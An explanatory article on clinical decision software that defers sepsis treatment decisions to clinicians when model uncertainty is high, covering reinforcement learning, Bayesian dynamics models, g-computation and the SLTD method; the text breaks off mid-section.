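# Uncertainty-aware treatment deferral in clinical decision support

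## Treating a patient step by step, and when software hands the decision back

Clinical decision software with uncertainty-aware treatment deferral learns from past medical records which treatment to recommend at each stage of an illness. It also estimates how well the records support each recommendation, and leaves the choice to a clinician when the support is too weak. Most of the research concerns illnesses that require the same decision repeatedly, such as sepsis, diabetes and HIV.

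A woman is in intensive care with septic shock. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response to infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain her blood pressure, so she also needs vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. More than 40% of such patients die in hospital, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it stopped helping and then starting vasopressors, but the right balance between the two is still disputed. Her doctors therefore have to decide repeatedly how much of each to give over the next few hours.

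The best-known software for this question is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It takes 48 features from the electronic record and recommends a broad dose band of fluid and of vasopressor for each four-hour window. It cannot use information that nobody records. In an example from Habli and colleagues, some of the patient's fluid loss cannot be measured, and the software might recommend more fluid when the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. A system with deferral could instead make no dose recommendation for that window and leave the decision to the doctor.

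### States, actions and value

These systems take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing a series of actions to maximise a total score. The *state* summarises the patient's condition at the moment of decision. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, built theirs from 38 recorded features, 33 of which change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results. An *action* is the treatment for the next time window. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. For a four-hour window, the fluid levels are none, less than half a litre, half a litre to one litre, one to two litres, and two litres or more.

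The *reward* is a numerical score of how the patient fares. Sun and Tang gave 100 points for survival, to discharge or to the end of the recorded course, and 0 otherwise. The AI Clinician's developers chose survival at 90 days. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defended that choice by citing trials in which treatment improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation but survival got worse. The *horizon* is the length of the course over which rewards count. In Sun and Tang's data, it is at most 80 hours, or 20 four-hour steps. The average course in the AI Clinician's data was about 14 steps.

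A *policy* is a rule that says which treatment to give in each state. Two policies matter throughout this subject. The *target policy* is the software's fixed treatment policy, whose use is in question. The *clinician policy* is the set of choices that clinicians make, which researchers usually have to estimate from records. The *value* of a policy π from state *s* at step *t* is the total reward to expect from following it until the last step *T*:

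$$V_{\pi,t}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{T} r_j \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ \pi\right]$$

If survival earns 100 points and everything else earns none, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a state's value is the percentage chance of survival. A value of 72 at eight in the morning means that 72 of 100 patients in that state would live if the policy treated them from then on.

Some of these definitions can affect what the software recommends. The four-hour step is a convention that most sepsis studies took from the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues themselves call it coarse, a compromise between how often hospitals record data and how fast patients change. When Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, the policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, provided that training used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour. The state can also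 leave out the patient's history. The AI Clinician bases each recommendation on the present state alone, so, as Habli and colleagues point out, it could recommend an abrupt change in vasopressor dose that no clinician would make. Sun and Tang used a neural network to include earlier readings and treatments in the state.

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds by trial and error, with a program making many mistakes as it improves. In health care, programs learn almost entirely from past records instead. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) attributes this constraint to the unacceptable risk of trying out treatments on patients. But records show the results only of treatments that clinicians chose, and the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the records capture only in part. A learned policy may therefore favour an action that few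 similar patients ever received. The AI Clinician's developers excluded rare actions to guard against this. Even so, in 237 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action no more than 5% of the time.

Software that does well on average can still do poorly for some patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a sepsis recommender that chooses among twelve treatment plans every four hours. They estimated its value from the records of 6,928 patients held out of training, on a scale that combines outcome at discharge with changes in severity before then. Overall, it scored 2.97 points above the clinicians who had treated these patients (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, it scored 2.98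 points below them (interval −6.24 to 1.38). That interval is too wide to show that the software did worse than clinicians in this group, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. Severity of illness, measured by a standard organ-failure score, brought no comparable drop, so a rule that handed only the sickest patients back to clinicians would probably have missed the problem.

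### Two ways of being unsure

At eight in the morning, the woman's future is uncertain for two reasons. One is *model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle on the right *dynamics model*. A dynamics model is a learned model of how a patient's state changes after a treatment. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drug that doctors have seldom prescribed to a particular type of patient. Suppose the records hold nine patients like this woman who received a high vasopressor dose early. A model in which most such patients recover and another in which most deteriorate may both fit nine cases tolerably well, but nine hundred cases would rule one of them out.

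The other reason is *outcome randomness*, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variation that would remain even if the dynamics were known exactly. Two patients with the same readings may get the same dose, yet only one patient's blood pressure recovers, because bodies and drug effects vary by chance. With enough records, the software can correctly estimate a 70% chance of recovery, but it still cannot predict whether this woman's blood pressure will recover, and more records of the same kind will not help.

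*Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for health-care AI, treats model uncertainty as the signal to abstain and outcome randomness as a sign that a case needs further evaluation. To see why this makes sense, suppose the target policy offers a 70% chance of survival and the clinician policy 60%, and both estimates are reliable. The patient's outcome is uncertain, but deferring to the clinician would still lower the chance of survival by ten percentage points. If the target policy's estimate were instead 40% under one plausible dynamics model and 90% under another, it would be unclear which policy is better, and this is the uncertainty that matters for deferral.

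The division is less clear in practice, though. If the record omits that some patients already have too much fluid in their bodies, their poor response to more fluid appears in the data as unexplained variation, and a model will treat it as outcome randomness even though the doctor can see the cause. High apparent randomness can therefore be a reason to hand the decision back when it reflects something the clinician can find out but the software has no data on.

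### Alerts, warnings and signatures

*Deferral* here means that the system makes no recommendation at one step and leaves the decision to the clinician. It may recommend a dose again at the next step, four hours later. The *deferral rate* is the share of decisions it defers. Hospitals already use several arrangements that look similar.

A risk alert predicts danger but proposes no treatment, so it has no recommendation to withhold. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* cites one such model, which can predict the onset of sepsis 4 to 12 hours before clinicians recognise it. The danger a patient is in also doesn't show how uncertain the treatment is, because a patient may be close to death when the right dose is clear, or fairly stable when two doses look equally defensible.

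A warning leaves the recommended dose on the screen, while deferral withholds it. Festor and colleagues sketched an interface that shows the suggested dose with a confidence score derived from model uncertainty and an estimate of how much the outcome might vary. Doctors had less information in an experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, where the AI Clinician's doses appeared with no range or confidence bound. Even with the added information, the clinician must work out how much to trust a suggestion such as "one litre, low confidence".

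Some systems require a doctor's signature on every decision. The AI Clinician is one of these, since it only advises and a doctor makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates. The software adds little if doctors form their own view of every case before they sign, but the signature protects nobody if they don't. Deferral is meant to ease this dilemma by identifying the decisions that most need a doctor's full attention. A hospital could use deferral and still require a signature on every dose, and a cautious one probably would. Whether deferral then saves the doctor any work depends on how far she can rely on the recommendations that the system does not withhold.

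### From single diagnoses to courses of treatment

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the idea of a program that declines to answer back to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects. In this older approach, called rejection learning, every rejection carries the same fixed penalty, so the program answers whenever its confidence exceeds a set threshold. The decision to reject a case does not depend on who will handle it or how well.

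In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took the human decision-maker into account and called the resulting method *learning to defer*. It replaces rejection learning's fixed penalty for a rejection with the error the human would make on that case. If the human is equally accurate on every case, the two methods are equivalent. Otherwise, they can lead to different decisions. In their example, a program that detects melanoma does badly on an unpigmented form of it. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the program should answer despite its low confidence.

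Mozannar and Sontag trained two functions together, a classifier that predicts and a rejector that decides who predicts. When all mistakes cost the same, the ideal rejector hands over a case *x* exactly when

$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M=Y \mid x),$$

where *Y* is the true answer and *M* is the expert's. A classifier that is 70% sure should defer to an expert who is right 85% of the time on such cases, and should not defer to one who is right 60% of the time. Training the two functions together matters because a classifier of limited capacity can then concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong.

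All of this assumes that cases are separate: one patient's skin image does not depend on the program's output for the last one. In treatment, the action at eight o'clock affects the patient's condition at noon. In an invented example, the woman with septic shock has a 90% chance of regaining her blood pressure by noon with a large volume of fluid, and a 70% chance with a smaller volume and more vasopressor. But excess fluid can damage the organs later. Suppose that after the large volume, even with the best care from noon onwards, her chance of survival is 70% if her pressure recovers and 50% if it does not. After the smaller volume, the chances are 85% and 60%. Overall survival is then 68% with the large volume and 77.5% with the smaller one. A rule based only on the next blood pressure reading favours the large volume and gives no reason to defer. If the system then hands over at noon,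 the doctor takes charge of a patient whose chance of survival is at most 70%, when it could have been 85% after the smaller volume.

Handing over early avoids this but takes staff time. Twenty such patients on four-hour steps generate 120 dosing decisions a day. A deferral rate of 10% sends 12 of them to clinicians, and a rate of 50% sends 60. With one-hour steps, which may produce better policies, the same rates would send 48 and 240. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of language models that pass work to human experts, points out that when experts have limited capacity, the burden of one more deferral depends on how busy they already are.

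Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, extended deferral to sequential treatment with a method called Sequential Learning to Defer (SLTD). They criticise earlier methods as myopic because those methods judge each handover by its immediate result. SLTD compares the value of deferring now with the value of deferring one step later, across many sampled dynamics models, and allows for further deferrals after that. Joshi and colleagues present it as the first learning-to-defer framework based on reinforcement learning. That claim is somewhat too strong, since Mozannar and Sontag had already noted in 2020 that researchers were starting to study deferral in reinforcement learning. The comparison between deferring now and one step later is more distinctive, and it depends on a dynamics model good enough to predict a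 patient's state after a treatment she has not yet received.

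## Learning how patients respond and simulating their possible futures

The simplest dynamics model is a table of counts. For each patient state and treatment, the software counts how many past patients moved to each next state, then turns the counts into probabilities. Suppose drug A helped 8 of 10 patients and drug B helped 150 of 200. Drug A has the higher success rate, 80% compared with 75%, but its rate is less certain because it comes from only 10 patients. A deferral rule depends on how far each estimated rate could be from the true rate.

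Bayesian estimation starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible success rates before looking at the data. Updating the prior with the counts gives the *posterior*, the distribution over possible dynamics models given the data. A uniform prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the posterior mean is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each drug's record. That gives 9 successes in 12 for drug A and 151 in 202 for drug B, so the means are nearly equal, at 0.750 and 0.748. The standard deviations are 0.120 for A and 0.030 for B. A's true success rate could plausibly be 0.6 or 0.9, but either value would be very unlikely for B.

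### From counts to a dynamics model

A treatment can usually lead to more than two states. For discrete states, Joshi and colleagues use a *Dirichlet* prior in SLTD, which assigns a positive number α to each possible next state. Each recorded transition from state *s* under treatment *a* adds one to the number for the state *s′* that the patient reached:

$$\alpha'_{s'} = \alpha_{s'} + n(s,a,s')$$

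Dividing each updated number by the sum of them all gives the mean probabilities. Suppose ten patients in the same state received a high vasopressor dose, and six improved, three stayed the same and one got worse. Adding these counts to a prior of (1, 1, 1) gives (7, 4, 2), so the mean probabilities are 54%, 31% and 15%. If no patient in that state received the treatment, the prior doesn't change and the uncertainty is greatest.

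The prior can strongly affect predictions when there are many states. The AI Clinician, for example, sorts patients into 750 states. With a prior of one for each possible next state, every treatment would start with 750 imaginary patients spread evenly across those states, and ten real patients would hardly change the predictions. Developers using that many states need much smaller prior values, or a prior that makes implausible transitions unlikely.

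Blood pressure and viral load are continuous, so exact values rarely repeat and counting them does not work. Here SLTD assumes that the next value follows a normal distribution whose mean and precision are both unknown, precision being one divided by the variance. The *normal-gamma* prior covers the two together, with a gamma distribution for the precision and, for any given precision, a normal distribution for the mean. The updated mean is a weighted average of the prior mean μ₀ and the average x̄ of the *n* observed values:

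$$\mu' = \frac{n_0\,\mu_0 + n\,\bar{x}}{n_0 + n}$$

The weight n₀ is the number of patients that the prior belief counts as. For example, if the prior mean is no change in blood pressure, n₀ is 2, and eight observed patients show an average rise of 10 mmHg, the new estimate is a rise of 8 mmHg. The estimated precision is lower if the eight patients differed a lot from one another or if their average was far from the prior mean. More records reduce the uncertainty about the mean and improve the estimate of how much patients vary, but they don't reduce the variation itself.

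SLTD fits a separate model for every time step because a treatment's effect can change during an illness, as when HIV evolves resistance to a drug. This avoids assumptions about how the dynamics change, but it requires a lot of data. If 200 records of a treatment in one state are spread evenly over 20 time steps, each model is fitted to only ten, and a treatment with as much evidence as drug B ends up about as uncertain as drug A. Joshi and colleagues note that building in knowledge of how the illness usually develops could reduce the number of records needed.

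### When the model is a neural network

These models are simple enough to update exactly. A state made of 40 measurements and their history needs a more flexible model, for which exact posteriors soon require too much computation. *Gaussian processes*, for example, put a probability distribution over smooth functions and give clear uncertainty estimates, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020, *G-Net*), so ten times as many records take about a thousand times as long. Most recent patient models are therefore neural networks with an approximate posterior.

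An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *Bayesian neural network* instead has a probability distribution for each weight, and drawing a value for every weight produces one complete dynamics model. The exact distribution can't be computed for networks of useful size, so researchers approximate it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) compared a Bayesian network with linear regression, a recurrent network and a plain feedforward network as models of septic patients, and preferred the feedforward network based on mean squared error. This error depends only on how close the predicted values are to the real ones, so it doesn't measure whether a model gives a realistic range.

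*Monte Carlo dropout* takes less computation because developers need to train only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training, usually to stop the network from memorising its data. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during prediction. Each pattern of missing units, called a mask, produces a slightly different network, which is treated as an approximate draw from the posterior. *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (2024), which predicts patients' outcomes under a chosen series of treatments, adds dropout without changing the rest of the model. The drawback is that the spread of the predictions depends heavily on the dropout rate and the size of the network, which the designer chooses.

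Also, if the network predicts only a single value, the spread of predictions across dropout masks reflects uncertainty about the average outcome but not how much patients vary around that average. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) makes this criticism of an earlier dropout-based method, and its own network predicts a variance alongside each outcome.

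An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of model uncertainty. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained each network on its own *bootstrap* sample, made by drawing *N* transitions at random with replacement from the *N* recorded, so some appeared several times and others never. Each network predicted a mean and a variance for the next state, with the variance representing outcome randomness. In simulated robot-control tasks, five networks were enough. Models that represented both kinds of uncertainty did best in all but the simplest task, and models that represented neither did worst. Chua and colleagues also warn that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data. In medicine, those inputs would come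 from unusual patients, for whom the variance matters most.

None of these methods covers every way a model can be wrong. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) includes in model uncertainty both the choice of model family and the range of parameters that fit the data within that family. Five networks of the same design, trained on overlapping samples of the same records, can agree closely and share the same mistake. If the records don't show that a patient has too much fluid in her body, every network in the ensemble and every model drawn from a Dirichlet posterior will leave it out.

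*Conformal prediction* sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's errors on patients held out of training. The usual coverage guarantee assumes that patients' data are interchangeable, which fails when treatments depend on earlier results. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (2025) reweights the held-out cases to reduce the resulting shortfall in coverage. This produces an interval around a treatment effect, but not the set of alternative models that SLTD needs to simulate from.

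### Drawing a patient's possible futures

The system can use a posterior, or a substitute for one, to simulate what might happen to the woman with septic shock between eight in the morning and the end of her treatment.

1. Draw one dynamics model from the posterior. With an ensemble, this means picking one network, and with dropout, one mask.
2. Start from her present state and choose the treatment that the policy under study prescribes.
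3. Draw her state at noon from the probabilities that the model gives for that state and treatment.
4. Choose the next treatment from her new state, draw the state after that, and continue to the horizon.
5. Add up the rewards along the way. This completes one simulated trajectory.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times with the same model. The average score estimates the policy's value under that model.
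7. Draw another model and start again.

The result is a list of values, one for each model, such as 72% survival under the first, 64% under the second and 75% under the third. These values differ because of model uncertainty, while trajectories under a single model differ because of outcome randomness.

Estimating outcomes from a finite number of simulated trajectories adds error. If the true survival rate under a model is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points with 100 trajectories and about half a point with 10,000. Running more simulations reduces this error but not model uncertainty, because it adds no patient data. When states are discrete, SLTD still samples models at random, but it avoids simulation error by calculating the value under each model directly, working backwards from the last time step.

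In this procedure the system uses one drawn model for each whole trajectory, which affects the result. Suppose a patient takes drug A twice, with the same unknown chance of improving each time. The chance of improving twice is 0.577 if the system keeps the same model, but 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 if it draws a new one before the second dose.

The two figures differ because, under a kept model, both doses share the same success rate. Models in which the drug works well produce many double successes and models in which it works badly produce few, so the average of the squared success rate exceeds the square of the average by exactly the posterior variance, 0.014. The first improvement is also evidence in the drug's favour. It raises the record from 9 in 12 to 10 in 13, so the chance of a second improvement is 76.9%, and 0.75 × 0.769 is 0.577. Redrawing the model discards that evidence. For drug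 B, the two methods differ by less than 0.001 because its record already covers 200 patients. Over ten doses of drug A, though, the chance of improving every time is 12.4% with a kept model and 5.6% with a redrawn one.

Chua and colleagues compared these two sampling schemes. In TS1, each simulated trajectory uses a newly drawn network from the ensemble at every step. In TS∞, it uses the same network throughout. TS∞ fits the assumption that the patient's true dynamics, though not known exactly, stay the same during treatment. In the robot tasks, the choice of scheme had only a small effect on performance, and the quality of the model mattered more. But the robot's controller only had to find the actions with the best average reward. A system that defers also has to detect whether its models disagree, and of the two schemes, only TS∞ allows this.

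SLTD does something in between. Each of its *K* samples is a sequence of models, one per time step, and SLTD keeps each sequence fixed while comparing policies. It draws the models for different steps independently, so a model in which a drug works unusually well at eight may be followed by one in which it works badly at noon. Independent draws are reasonable for errors that come from small samples, since each step's model learns from different transitions. But some errors have a common cause. If an unrecorded factor makes a drug look better than it is at every step, the sampled sequences will vary too little to reveal the error.

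### Splitting the variance

The *law of total variance* divides the uncertainty about an outcome *Y* into the two parts, with *M* standing for the dynamics model:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M)\right]}_{\text{outcome randomness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid M]\right)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The first term is the variance of the outcome under each model, averaged over all the models. The second is the variance of the expected outcome across models. For one dose of drug A, with improvement scored as 1 and no improvement as 0, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Outcome randomness accounts for 0.173 of it and model uncertainty for 0.014.

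For drug B, the total variance is 0.189, of which model uncertainty makes up only 0.001. Drug B's total is slightly larger than the other drug's, even though it has data from twenty times as many patients. A system that deferred whenever total variance was high would treat the two drugs almost identically, and would be slightly more likely to defer on drug B despite its better evidence.

Model uncertainty matters more over a longer course. If one success rate applies throughout and the score is the number of improvements, model uncertainty makes up 8% of drug A's variance after one dose, half after 12 doses and 62.5% after 20. This happens because lucky and unlucky doses partly cancel out, while a mistaken success rate affects every dose in the same direction. Redrawing the model at each step would give a total variance of 3.75 after 20 doses, when it should be 9.23.

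Chua and colleagues estimate the two parts from simulations. They calculate outcome randomness as the variance among trajectories that share a network, averaged over the networks, and model uncertainty as the variance between the networks' average results. Accurate estimates need many trajectories per network. Their robot experiments used 20 trajectories and five networks, or four trajectories per network, which was enough to choose good actions. But with four simulated patients per model, the estimated model uncertainty for one dose of drug A would be about 0.058, four times the true figure, because chance differences between such small groups add to the variance between models. With a thousand patients per model, the estimate is about 1% too high.

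SLTD applies the same law to the reward at the end of treatment, so that a clinician who takes over can see why the system deferred. Joshi and colleagues break down the uncertainty at the first deferral for one example trajectory in each of two settings. Model uncertainty was 0.233 out of a total of 26.190 in an artificial test environment, and 34.16 out of 3,418.17 in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Both are about 1% of the total, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the main source of uncertainty was the variability of the environment itself.

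That 1% may be too low. To make the calculation manageable, Joshi and colleagues fix one estimate of the dynamics parameters, draw *K* models from the distribution it defines, and count differences among those models as model uncertainty. This leaves out uncertainty about the estimate itself, which might have differed if the records had covered other patients. An extreme version of this shortcut would fix drug A's success rate at 0.75. The total variance would still be 0.1875, but all of it would count as outcome randomness, and a clinician could not tell that the rate came from only ten patients. SLTD does not go that far, because its sampled models still vary, but a small figure for model uncertainty is weak evidence that the records were sufficient.

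### When a simulation can be read causally

Choosing a treatment for a patient requires predicting what would happen if that patient received it. A dynamics model learned from records predicts what happened to patients who did receive it, and the two predictions differ when doctors give more vasopressor to patients who are already doing worse. The standard method for predicting the effects of several treatment decisions from such records is *g-computation*, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced. It estimates how each measurement depends on the patient's history and treatment, then simulates patients forward under a chosen treatment strategy and records their outcomes.

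For two decisions, let *h* be the patient's history, *a₀* the first treatment that the strategy *g* prescribes, *l* the readings that follow, and *a₁* the second treatment, which may depend on those readings. The probability of outcome *y* is then

$$P(y \mid h, g) = \sum_{l} P(l \mid h, a_0)\; P(y \mid h, a_0, l, a_1)$$

In the earlier example, the 68% survival after a large fluid volume is this sum, 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5, where *l* is blood pressure at noon. With many steps and dozens of measurements, the sum has too many terms to write out, so g-computation approximates it by sampling trajectories as in the list above.

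The simulation has to include intermediate readings. The dose at eight partly determines blood pressure at noon, which partly determines the dose at noon. Holding noon blood pressure constant in the analysis removes some of the first dose's effect, while ignoring it mixes the second dose's effect with that of the condition that prompted it. G-computation simulates how the first dose changes blood pressure, then uses the changed pressure to choose the second dose.

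It can also estimate the effects of strategies that respond to the patient. Li and colleagues contrast "a litre of fluid every hour for three hours" with a strategy that gives a litre only in hours when blood pressure is below 65. Some other methods can estimate the effect of the first strategy but not the second. Any policy with deferral is of the second kind, because whether the system defers at a given time depends on the patient's condition at that time.

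Three assumptions allow a causal reading of the result:

- *Consistency*: a patient who in fact received the treatments that the strategy prescribes has the outcome that the strategy would have produced.
- *Sequential exchangeability*: at each step, once the recorded history is taken into account, nothing else influences both the treatment and later outcomes. Hidden confounding breaks this assumption.
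- *Positivity*: for every history that can occur, clinicians sometimes choose the treatment that the strategy prescribes.

Records can show that positivity is poorly satisfied, and for sepsis they often do. In 237 of the AI Clinician's 750 states, clinicians rarely chose the action it recommended. Li and colleagues note that a model can do without positivity if it extrapolates correctly to treatments it has never seen, but that assumption is harder to check. Sequential exchangeability is a worse problem, because no amount of the same data can confirm it. A wide posterior can indicate poor positivity, since model uncertainty is large where records are few. Hidden confounding doesn't widen the posterior, so with a million records it would be very narrow around the wrong answer.

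G-Net is a recurrent neural network built for g-computation. It predicts the patient's measurements in a fixed order, so that each can depend on those already drawn, and adds an error drawn at random from the network's past errors on held-out patients. Because all the errors come from one pool, a stable patient's next reading is no more predictable in the simulation than that of a patient in shock. Li and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and point out that repeated simulation with one set of network weights ignores model uncertainty. They propose drawing a dropout mask before each trajectory and holding it fixed until the end, which is the same idea as TS∞.

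In *Uncertainty Quantification for Conditional Treatment Effect Estimation under Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025), Deng, Xiong and colleagues developed this further with both dropout and ensembles. They found that the added uncertainty estimates helped most in avoiding the worst clinical outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Treatment Selection for Clinical Time Series* (2024) uses such estimates to choose between treatments, weighing both the predicted outcome and the certainty of the prediction.

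Even a perfect simulation could not establish exactly how likely a patient is to do better on one treatment than on another. Each patient receives one treatment at a time, so records never show what the other would have done for the same person. Suppose we knew that drug A helps 75% of patients and drug B helps 74.8%. The share of patients whom A would help and B would not could still be anything from 0.2% to 25.2%. At the low end, nearly everyone who responds to one drug responds to both. At the high end, about a quarter of patients respond only to A and another quarter only to B. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar, 2024) derives bounds of this kind because the data cannot determine a single figure. Deferral does not need that figure, because it compares the average results of two policies for patients in the same state.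 But the records could not support a message on the woman's doctor's screen saying "A has a 20% chance of working better for her than B."

### Patient models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often call a model of this kind a *medical world model*. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, define it by the probability of the next patient state given the present state and an action, so it is a dynamics model. It differs from earlier dynamics models in scale and in the range of data that goes into the state, from scans to free text. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met a strict definition. Both reviews treat uncertainty as essential. Liu and colleagues want models to represent it along with the errors that build up over a long simulation, and Fan and colleagues ask for uncertainty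 calibrated over whole trajectories before a model supports clinical planning.

Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, trained one such model on the intensive-care records of 21,233 patients with sepsis, and another on those of 21,595 patients on ventilators. medDreamer compresses a patient's history into a hidden numerical state and predicts how that state will change. Its input includes which measurements are missing and how long ago each was last taken, because a doctor's decision whether to order a test is itself informative. A treatment policy then learns in two phases, first from 50 steps of real history followed by 10 simulated steps, and then entirely from simulated runs of 15 steps. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of simulated steps in the first phase, 5 or 10 worked better than 30 or 50, as one would expect if simulated patients drift away from real ones over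 time.

The next hidden state in medDreamer is random, so repeated runs for one patient produce different futures. But Xu and colleagues train only one model for each task and describe no ensemble or posterior over models. (The posterior in their equations is over the patient's hidden state after a new reading.) The system can simulate a patient dying or recovering after a given dose, but it has no way to show that, say, only nine patients in its training data received that dose.

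medDreamer's headline results also need to be read with care. Xu and colleagues estimate that sepsis mortality would be 14.25% under the learned policy, compared with an interval of 22.12% to 24.77% under clinicians, but the 95% interval printed beside their estimate, 14.6% to 17.5%, does not contain it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that medDreamer reduced mortality by a relative 20.9% for sepsis and 16.0% for ventilation, about half of what the figures in Xu and colleagues' table imply. All of these numbers are estimates from past records, and none comes from treating patients as medDreamer recommends.

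Language models are now used in two roles in this field. *EHRWorld* (2026) uses them as the simulator. It fine-tunes general-purpose language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on patient records to generate the results of tests and treatments. The model adds each result permanently to the patient's history and continues from there, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

In the other role, the language model makes the decisions and consults a separate patient model. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, a system that proposes several combinations of fluid and vasopressor, uses a patient model to predict the effects of each over the next four hours, and then picks one. The patient model, trained on 20,092 intensive-care stays, predicts the mean and variance of a normal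 distribution for the next state, but passes only the mean to the language model. A dose expected to bring blood pressure to 70 ± 3 mmHg therefore looks the same as one expected to bring it to 70 ± 15 mmHg. The discarded variance could help a system decide when a doctor should step in.

Access to simulated futures did not reliably improve decisions either. When Wu and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models access to the patient model without further training, the estimated value of the treatment choices rose from 6.13 to 7.61 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 8.32 to 8.78 for o3, but fell from 8.17 to 4.05 for Gemini-3-Flash. They attribute such failures to the language models misreading the simulated responses and favoring short-term improvements. SepsisAgent, which they trained to use the simulator, scored higher than all the methods they compared it with, although these scores were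 also estimated from records. The experiment did not test whether giving the untrained models the variance as well would have helped them.

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes fuller use of repeated sampling. Its model uses 64 measurements and 25 types of clinical event, and was designed to help hospitals plan beds and staff. Li and colleagues generated 16 possible 14-day courses for each of 670 patients, which cut the simulation error to a quarter of what a single course would give. All 16 courses came from one network with fixed parameters, so they differ only through that network's estimate of the randomness in outcomes. The model's ranges were too narrow at first, so the researchers widened them by recalibrating on validation data. This recalibration corrects the ranges' width on average, but it cannot identify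 patients for whom the network had little relevant training data.

That may be good enough for bed planning, because errors about individual patients partly cancel across a ward. But deferral concerns one patient at a time, and SLTD's central calculation is the share of sampled dynamics models in which handing over now is better than waiting. With a single trained network, that share can only be 0% or 100%. To use medDreamer or the intensive-care model this way, developers would first have to train several versions of it, or add dropout and check that the resulting spread reflects real uncertainty.

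## Rules that turn simulated futures into a decision to defer

Joshi and colleagues designed SLTD for a hospital that receives a treatment policy developed elsewhere. The policy may work well on average but suit this hospital's patients badly, and regulation may prevent the hospital from retraining it. SLTD uses the hospital's own records to decide, for every patient state *s* and time step *t*, whether the software or a clinician should choose the treatment.

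SLTD compares two values. Let V_defer be the value if the clinician chooses the treatment at step *t*, and V_target the value if the target policy chooses it. In both cases the same deferral rule applies from step *t* + 1 onwards, so the software makes some of the later decisions and clinicians make others. The gain from deferring is *G* = V_defer − V_target. The system defers when

$$P(G > c) > \tau,$$

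where *P* is the posterior probability, *c* is the cost of a deferral and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

Because the later steps follow the same rule in both cases, the gain depends only on who makes the present choice. Suppose the software and the clinicians would give the same dose at eight in the morning, but the software would give a dangerous one at noon. A rule that compared software all day with clinicians all day would defer at eight. In SLTD the gain from deferring at eight is zero, because the system can still defer at noon. It therefore defers only the noon decision, which saves a clinician's time.

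### Working backwards from the last step

The gain at eight depends on who will decide at noon, so SLTD starts at the end of treatment and works back.

1. Fit a posterior over dynamics models for each time step from the hospital's records, and another over rewards.
2. Draw *K* models, each a sequence with one model per time step. Joshi and colleagues used 200.
3. At the last step, compute V_defer and V_target for every state under each model.
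4. For each state, find the share of models in which the gain exceeds *c*. If the share is above τ, mark that state for deferral at that step.
5. Move back one step and repeat, using the deferral decisions from the later steps.
6. After reaching the first step, run the whole procedure again. Joshi and colleagues used five such passes, which they call bootstraps.

For each model, the *Bellman equation* gives the value at one step from the values at the next:

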